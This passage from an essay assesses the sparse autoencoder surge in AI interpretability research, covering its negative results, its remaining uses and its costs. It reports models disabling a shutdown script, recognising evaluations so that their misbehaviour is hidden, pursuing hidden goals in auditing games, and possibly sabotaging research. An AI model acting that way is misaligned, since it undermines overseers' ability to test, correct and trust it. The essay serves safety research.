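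Defenders of surges can point to how quickly the negative results followed one another. The earliest one on a downstream task that Kantamneni and colleagues knew of, by Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger, dates from September 2024. In that work, SAE latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography. Farrell's experiments followed in October, the papers by Wu and colleagues and Heap and colleagues in January 2025, the tests on 113 tasks in February, and Google DeepMind's post in March. These six negative results came within about seven months, on different tasks and from several institutions.

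This was also quick compared with earlier surges. A simple general test of saliency maps took about five years to appear. Researchers studying SAEs could learn from that episode, and Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo's test as their model. The field also rewarded the bad news. Google DeepMind's team published its post on a forum whose moderators promoted it, partly because it reported negative results. Carlini had earlier complained that people gain nothing by breaking their own methods.

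But Anthropic's paper had come out on 4 October 2023, 11 months before the first of these negative results, in September 2024, and more than 17 months before Google DeepMind announced its decision. The simple methods that eventually beat SAEs already existed. Researchers had been training linear probes on neural networks since at least 2016. Smith and colleagues could have compared a probe with an SAE as soon as they had an SAE for a reasonably capable model.

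Good SAEs for such models were scarce outside the large laboratories until Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024. That scarcity is a fair excuse for outsiders not testing SAEs sooner, and it may explain why the negative results began to appear soon after the release. The large laboratories had their own SAEs, so they don't have that excuse. The scarcity also doesn't show that many researchers were needed to reach the negative results, since one team made the SAEs that both probing studies used.

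The group that did the testing was also small. The five results other than the steering study had 19 authors between them, three of whom worked on more than one. Some of the connections go back to the start of the surge. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) thanked Conmy for discussions about their experiments. Their supporters included Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund (another funder of work on AI risk) and MATS, which later also supported the study of the 113 tasks.

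A rough calculation suggests that the starting date mattered more than the number of teams. If each of the four tests takes a team four months, four teams working in parallel would finish a year sooner than one team working through them in sequence, which would need 16 months. But a single team that started in October 2023 would have finished in February 2025, a month before the actual announcement. Four teams starting on the same day would have finished in February 2024, before most of the SAE variants existed.

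The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of starting early, because the SAEs of 2023 were worse and came from smaller models. A failure then would have been easier to blame on poor training, and four results from one team would have been less independent than results from several teams. Researchers might reasonably have repeated the tests in 2024 with better SAEs. Even so, an early failure on harmful requests or a similar task would have given people designing new variants something to improve other than reconstruction. A few teams would have had to start testing sooner, and the field already had enough people for that.

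## After the retreat: what stayed useful and what the effort cost

Whether the SAE surge was wasteful depends partly on what people could still do with SAEs after the excitement passed. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wrote the March 2025 announcement slightly provocatively to help the field shift its attention, and that he still considers SAEs a fairly useful tool. The next question is which tasks they suit, because a tool that beats the alternatives on a few tests and loses to them on many may have succeeded by chance.

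### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) proposes a rule to explain the mixed record. It argues, as Google DeepMind's team does, that SAEs are good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of and poor at acting on concepts people already have in mind. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers named a concept, such as harmful intent, and the method had to detect or produce it, whereas in a discovery task the method has to find the concept itself.

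They give two reasons for the difference. An SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activation, so a probe that reads the activation has an advantage. And mistakes do less harm in discovery, because people can check a candidate before they rely on it. If a latent for protests misses a third of the headlines about protests, a researcher can still take the idea from the latent, have a language model label all the headlines, and see whether the ones about protests got more clicks. When a detector misses a third of harmful requests, no later step catches them.

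Their main example is hypothesis generation. The researchers begin with a large set of texts and an outcome, such as news headlines and how many readers engaged with each. They convert each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train an SAE on the embeddings. Then they pick the latents that best predict engagement and have a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods that count phrases or group words into topics. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

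The checking step matters because, with 60,000 latents and the usual 5 percent significance level, about 3,000 would seem to predict clicks even if none really did. If researchers test the best 20 on fresh headlines, they should expect only one false success.

The same five people wrote the headline study and proposed the rule, so the study unsurprisingly fits it. Their other main example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Experiments in which the researchers intervened on the model supported this. The example is a good one because people would have been unlikely to look for such planning with a probe. But Peng and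 colleagues drew their rule from a handful of results they already knew, so other cases make a better test.

### Testing the rule on other cases

One such case comes from people who had helped to end the surge. Lewis Smith and Nanda, who both worked on Google DeepMind's negative results, also co-wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for analysing large collections of text. The researchers fed each text to an open Meta model and recorded the highest value that each latent reached in that text. To compare two collections, they looked for latents that were active much more often in one than in the other.

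They first tried this on collections whose differences they knew, such as descriptions of films from different genres. A language model gave each of the top five latents 1 point if it matched the known difference, half a point if it was related and none otherwise. The average was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for answers written in different tones. They then compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other leading models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often. Their method found bigger differences than methods that used only language models, and its analysis was two to eight times cheaper. That comparison excludes the cost of training the SAE, which the company Goodfire had already paid.

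The toolkit can also look for concepts that occur together unexpectedly. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts in which two latents are active, and p₁₂ is the share in which both are, the score is

NPMI = ln(p₁₂ / (p₁p₂)) / (−ln p₁₂)

This score is 0 if the latents are unrelated and 1 if neither is ever active without the other. If, in a collection of 1,000 texts, a latent for Croatian is active in 10 and a latent for emojis in 20, including all 10 of the Croatian ones, the score is 0.85. Jiang and colleagues planted links like this one in ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered them. A language model that read the same collection found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. But 65,536 latents form about two billion pairs, so someone still has to review the highest-scoring pairs and decide which are interesting.

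Goodfire's SAE has 65,536 latents but only 61,521 descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful ones. Safety researchers looking for dangerous behaviour would most want to see those latents.

Anthropic's auditing game tested SAEs on a task closer to what alignment researchers had hoped they would do. Sam Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked several teams, only some of which could use an SAE, to find out what it was. Nanda says that most teams succeeded and that one with an SAE won easily, since its member in New York finished before the people on the Pacific coast had started work. However, the teams also had a dataset containing some of the documents used to instil the goal, which were obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind points out that some of the solutions were therefore an elaborate way of searching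 texts by meaning. It calls the study great work but doubts that this approach would carry over to a real hidden goal, where investigators may not have such documents.

In a simpler game, which Nanda supervised at MATS, a model learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, but so did methods that don't use the model's internals, so an SAE can find something unknown and still not be worth the effort. According to Google DeepMind, the best known way to extract a secret from a model is now to write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret is", and let it continue.

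There are also exceptions in which SAEs did well even though people knew the concept beforehand. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts with a property the user had named, SAEs matched or beat ordinary embeddings. Google DeepMind cites a study in which SAEs seemed better than other methods for building classifiers that spot personal data, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

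The clearest setback for SAEs after the retreat came in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before releasing the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. To suppress this awareness, Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one that seemed to be a test and one that did not, and subtracted it while the model worked. This raised the misbehaviour rate to roughly 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this steering vector, even though it came from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind's team says that a year earlier it would have predicted that SAEs would help with abstract concepts like test awareness.

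Even the simple method took some trial and error. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more. A vector might also partly encode misbehaviour itself, and so cause the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind does not think that happened here, but thinks it is important to check for.

| Task | Concept known beforehand? | How SAEs did |
|---|---|---|
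| Explaining which headlines attract readers | No | Better than language models and older methods |
| Comparing the answers of different models | No | Bigger differences found, at lower cost |
| Finding a model's hidden goal | No | Winning team used one, but semantic search could also work |
| Finding a secret word | No | Worked fairly often, as did simpler methods |
| Searching for texts with a named property | Yes | As good as ordinary embeddings or better |
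| Spotting personal data | Yes | Better overall, worse on English text alone |
| Suppressing awareness of tests | Yes | No better than a vector from one pair of prompts |

Peng and colleagues seem to have the overall pattern right, but the exceptions suggest that novelty is only part of the explanation. Whether a method that takes less work can reach the same answer probably matters more. Someone who knows the concept can usually collect examples and train a probe, and someone who doesn't may still get the answer by prompting the model in the right way. SAEs are most useful when there are thousands of possible answers and no easy way to list them.

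Specialists have not settled this either. In their survey, Barez and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to the one Peng's rule implies. They list SAEs among the promising methods for monitoring a model while people use it, which usually means watching for known dangers. For auditing a model before release, where discovery matters more, they leave SAEs out and recommend behavioural tests, probes and automated pipelines.

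The best results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are mostly about text, and Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs on medical records and speeches in Congress. A government that funds general science would count this as a benefit of the surge, but a funder who paid for SAEs to make AI safer should probably count only part of it.

### Did people leave too quickly?

Some researchers think the field went from too much enthusiasm to too little. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (writing as agarriga) complains that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else. He calls this an overcorrection. He thinks SAEs are the best attempt so far to separate the concepts a language model uses, and that nobody can fully understand these models without finding those concepts.

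He is frank about their weaknesses. SAEs still explain only about 80 percent of the variance in a model's activations. Since variance is a squared quantity, the error is larger than that sounds, with a typical size of about 45 percent (the square root of 0.2) of the variation in the activations. But he argues that researchers can work around it. They write the activation as

h = ĥ + e

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is the error, and treat e as one more part of the model. If e hardly affects the behaviour they are studying, the SAE has captured what they need. If e matters a lot, they at least know not to trust the SAE's account of that behaviour. An incomplete SAE can therefore still be useful, provided that people look at the error each time.

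Garriga-Alonso also thinks that critics blame SAEs for other people's mistakes. When SAEs trained on random models got good interpretability scores, he took this mainly as a sign that the automatic descriptions of latents were poor, and he expects those descriptions to improve as language models do. He has several ideas for better SAEs, such as letting earlier words influence which latents are active. This shows that people still had things to try, but not that better SAEs would beat a probe.

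He admits that SAEs did not help his own research, which was on networks small enough to analyse by hand. He also missed the peak of the excitement and so, he says, avoided the disappointment. He is therefore less likely than most people who write about SAEs to be defending his own past work, but he also has less experience using them on large models.

In Zollman's simulations, communities that share every result can abandon a good method because everyone sees the same few unlucky experiments. The retreat from SAEs looks a bit like that, since one post by a famous team changed many people's minds. Garriga-Alonso describes the post as the inflection point. But people had different reasons for leaving. Lee Sharkey, who had supervised one of the two papers that started the surge, gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to take apart a model's weights instead of its activations. Google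 DeepMind's team left after practical tests. People who leave for unrelated reasons are less likely to all be making the same mistake.

Work on SAEs also continued. In December 2025, nine months after its retreat, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its free collection of SAEs. Jiang and colleagues' toolkit appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, and other SAE studies from that year include both new criticisms and the partial rebuttal on steering. These examples don't show whether the yearly number of papers rose or fell, but they do rule out the worst outcome in Zollman's model, in which nobody is left to discover that the method was better than it looked.

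Some researchers may even have stayed with a topic too long. Nanda says the field has corrected its focus on SAEs a fair bit, but he also knows people who still do work that was popular three years earlier, such as working out how tiny networks solve simple algorithmic tasks, which he no longer finds very productive. Some researchers hear about new findings much later than others, so a field can overreact and underreact at the same time. He finds it hard to say what the field needs at any given moment because it is growing so quickly.

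### The pragmatic strategy and the ambitious one

Google DeepMind's team turned its experience into a general strategy in December 2025. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. Now they start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would clearly help make powerful AI safe. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.

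Their study of shutdown resistance shows how this works. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, where it could disable the script that was going to shut it down. It sometimes did so, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or obey. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They didn't need an SAE or any other tool that looks inside the model.

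The team also limits how long people explore without results, aiming to know within two weeks whether an idea shows promise. Suppose 1 idea in 20 is good and a researcher works 48 weeks a year. Spending 24 weeks on each idea allows two attempts, with a 10 percent chance that at least one is good. Spending two weeks on each allows 24 attempts and raises that chance to 71 percent. But if a good idea has only a 1 in 10 chance of showing promise within two weeks, the chance of finding one falls to 11 percent, about the same as with two longer attempts. Google DeepMind lets people continue past the deadline if they deliberately choose to, and accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

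Richard Ngo, who had earlier defended interpretability against demands for a worked-out path to impact, made a similar objection in a comment under the post. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. He thinks planning backwards from impact steers people away from important science. One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that many people in AI safety sincerely expect such steps to reduce the risk substantially.

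The older goal has other defenders. Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on TopK SAEs, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* within days of Google DeepMind's post. Nanda, who often argues with people on that side, says some of them expect to understand enough of a model that the rest won't matter. Others doubt this but argue that ambitious research produces useful tools along the way, as it did with SAEs. Nanda calls this second view reasonable, although he doesn't share it. He is more skeptical of the claim that a method that loses to probes today will overtake them in a year or two, because nobody can test it now. He thinks a method that will be useful in two years should probably be doing something useful already.

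Research on small networks supports both sides. Barez and colleagues describe a network trained on group operations, a simple kind of abstract algebra. Researchers proposed an explanation of how it worked in 2023. Another group argued in 2024 that this was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third group then showed that both were incomplete and found a broader account that covered them. Each new paper corrected the earlier work, as defenders of surges would hope, though someone counting papers might have called the second and third redundant because they studied the same small problem. But it took three groups to explain a network that is tiny compared with a commercial model, so a complete explanation of a commercial model looks very distant.

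Google DeepMind's team calls ambitious research one bet among several and does not ask people to stop it. The team says some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its argument is about where the next person should go. It expects curiosity-driven work to attract more people than it deserves because researchers enjoy it most. In response to the objection that reverse-engineering may not be overcrowded, the team says this is "pretty hard to tell". Few teams are better placed to know, so outsiders who confidently say the field has too many or too few people are probably overconfident.

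In the post, the team also calls on other researchers to join it, and looks forward to a time when its approach is no longer neglected. If enough people do, this will be another surge. It might waste less than the last one, since people would work on many different tasks and compare their methods with simple baselines from the start. The danger is that they will all adopt the same few proxy tasks. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a badly chosen test but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically. A hundred teams working to improve their scores on that test would waste their time, just as they would by working to reduce reconstruction error.

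### What the same people would have done instead

To judge what SAE researchers would have done without SAEs, it helps to split the question into parts, because people who disagree about the total often disagree about only one of them. For one person, let w be the value of the SAE work itself and s the later value of the skills they gained from it. Let q be the chance that they would otherwise have worked on another alignment problem, and v the value of that work. The net benefit of joining the surge is

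w + s − qv

For a beginner, suppose w is 0.1, s is 0.3, q is 0.3 and v is 1. The net benefit is 0.1, even though the research was nearly worthless. For a senior researcher, suppose w is 0.5, s is 0.1 because they already have most of the skills, q is 0.9 and v is 3. The net benefit is −2.1, which cancels the gains from 21 beginners. These numbers are invented, and the beginner's net benefit would be −0.2 if q were 0.6, but they illustrate how a surge can be good for most of the people in it and bad for the field.

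The critics' own testimony suggests that q may be low for beginners. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël calls interpretability a honeypot that is very successful at attracting new technical people, some of whom might never have come for another topic. He thinks most of them should then move on to something else, unless they are unusually good at interpretability. He had introduced many students to the subject himself and came to believe he had steered too many towards it.

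He also describes a loss the formula leaves out. Interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and people who tried hard to get in and failed became disappointed and lost motivation. The field can therefore lose people in a surge even if they never wrote a paper on the popular topic. The formula also omits the time of mentors, who could have supervised something else.

Charbel-Raphaël was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability, although he singled out the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI and asked them for a written plan of what they expected to achieve. He preferred technical work that would help governments regulate AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable. He also predicted that if DeepMind ever caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely be through ordinary prompting.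 The shutdown study relied on prompting and written reasoning, much as he expected, though it examined a different behaviour and found confusion instead of deception. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a fair counterexample, because researchers had to change the model's activations to learn what its test scores didn't show.

That audit is also Google DeepMind's main evidence that skills transfer. Lindsey's team had only five people, and the Google DeepMind team thinks interpretability researchers were the right people for the job, even though the method explained very little about the model. They knew how to manipulate activations and were used to testing several explanations of a strange result. Hoagy Cunningham's career is further evidence. He led one of the two papers that began the SAE surge, and later showed at Anthropic that probes work well on leading models, including for requests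 about bioweapons and cybercrime. Nanda also now describes himself as a convert to probes.

This is encouraging, but it comes from people judging their own skills, all of whom found good jobs in the field. Beginners who spent a year adjusting an SAE's loss and then left would give a different account, and nobody has collected those accounts. They also may not have needed SAEs to learn these skills. Google DeepMind's team says that careful hypothesis testing is hardly unique to interpretability, and finds it difficult to judge whether safety research has too much of it or too little. A year of testing probes or auditing models might have taught the same habits and produced more useful results, in which case most of the skills gained should not count in favour of the surge.

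Barez and colleagues warn that putting too much into mechanistic interpretability could leave AI systems less safe if other measures would reduce the risk sooner, as might happen when a developer delays behavioural safeguards. They class this opportunity cost as a long-term risk, but consider false confidence in incomplete explanations a problem today. Training one of the newer relatives of SAEs on a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger. Barez and colleagues advise investors to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the money. The advice is sensible, but they do not make such an estimate themselves, and anyone who tried would need values for q and v that nobody has.

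### Whether automated researchers could do the checking

The best argument for crowds has been that they expose failures. If AI systems could find those failures cheaply, a field would need fewer people to do it. Nanda's latest group of MATS scholars was notably more productive than earlier ones. He guesses that language models are the reason, since they explain unfamiliar material well and speed up newcomers more than experts. He thinks interpretability may be easier to speed up than much of AI development, because it uses relatively little computing power and many projects need only small, new programs.

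Barez and colleagues describe agents that go further by choosing an interpretability tool, running it on a model, and planning the next experiment from the result. An agent that suspects a hidden gender bias, for example, could train a probe for gender, turn it into a steering vector and test whether the model uses that direction. So far, though, tools for inspecting a model's internals have given such agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour alone, and interpretability methods have also failed to beat simple baselines in some other comparisons.

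A hundred automated checks may also be worth much less than a hundred human ones. If n checks are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent checks. Copies of the same AI system are likely to make the same mistakes. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred of them are worth 4.8 independent checks, and no number of copies can be worth more than 5. Ten human teams with a correlation of 0.05 are worth 6.9. Using AI systems from different developers would help, but only if those systems really do fail in different ways.

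The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues shows how automated research could go wrong. An agent told to repeat the earlier comparison, in which SAEs seemed to do well, would have confirmed the wrong conclusion however many times it ran. Noticing that the baseline was too weak was the difficult part, and it took people who wanted to know whether the advantage was real. An AI system might learn to do this too, but Nanda warns that interpretability still depends partly on judgement, and that a misaligned system could sabotage research in ways that are harder to notice when results are not fully objective.

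Automation would also make SAE variants easier to produce. If agents write ten times as many papers and run ten times as many checks, the share of unchecked claims stays the same, and human readers have far more to read. A field would gain only if it put a larger share of the saved effort into checking than it puts into checking now.

The larger effect may be on how many people a research direction needs to reach critical mass. Nanda suggests that one of the most useful things people could do now is prepare research agendas for automated researchers to work on later at great scale. If three people and many agents could build the tools and find the small problems that a neglected direction lacks, a field could try more directions at once, and fewer of them would need a surge to get started.
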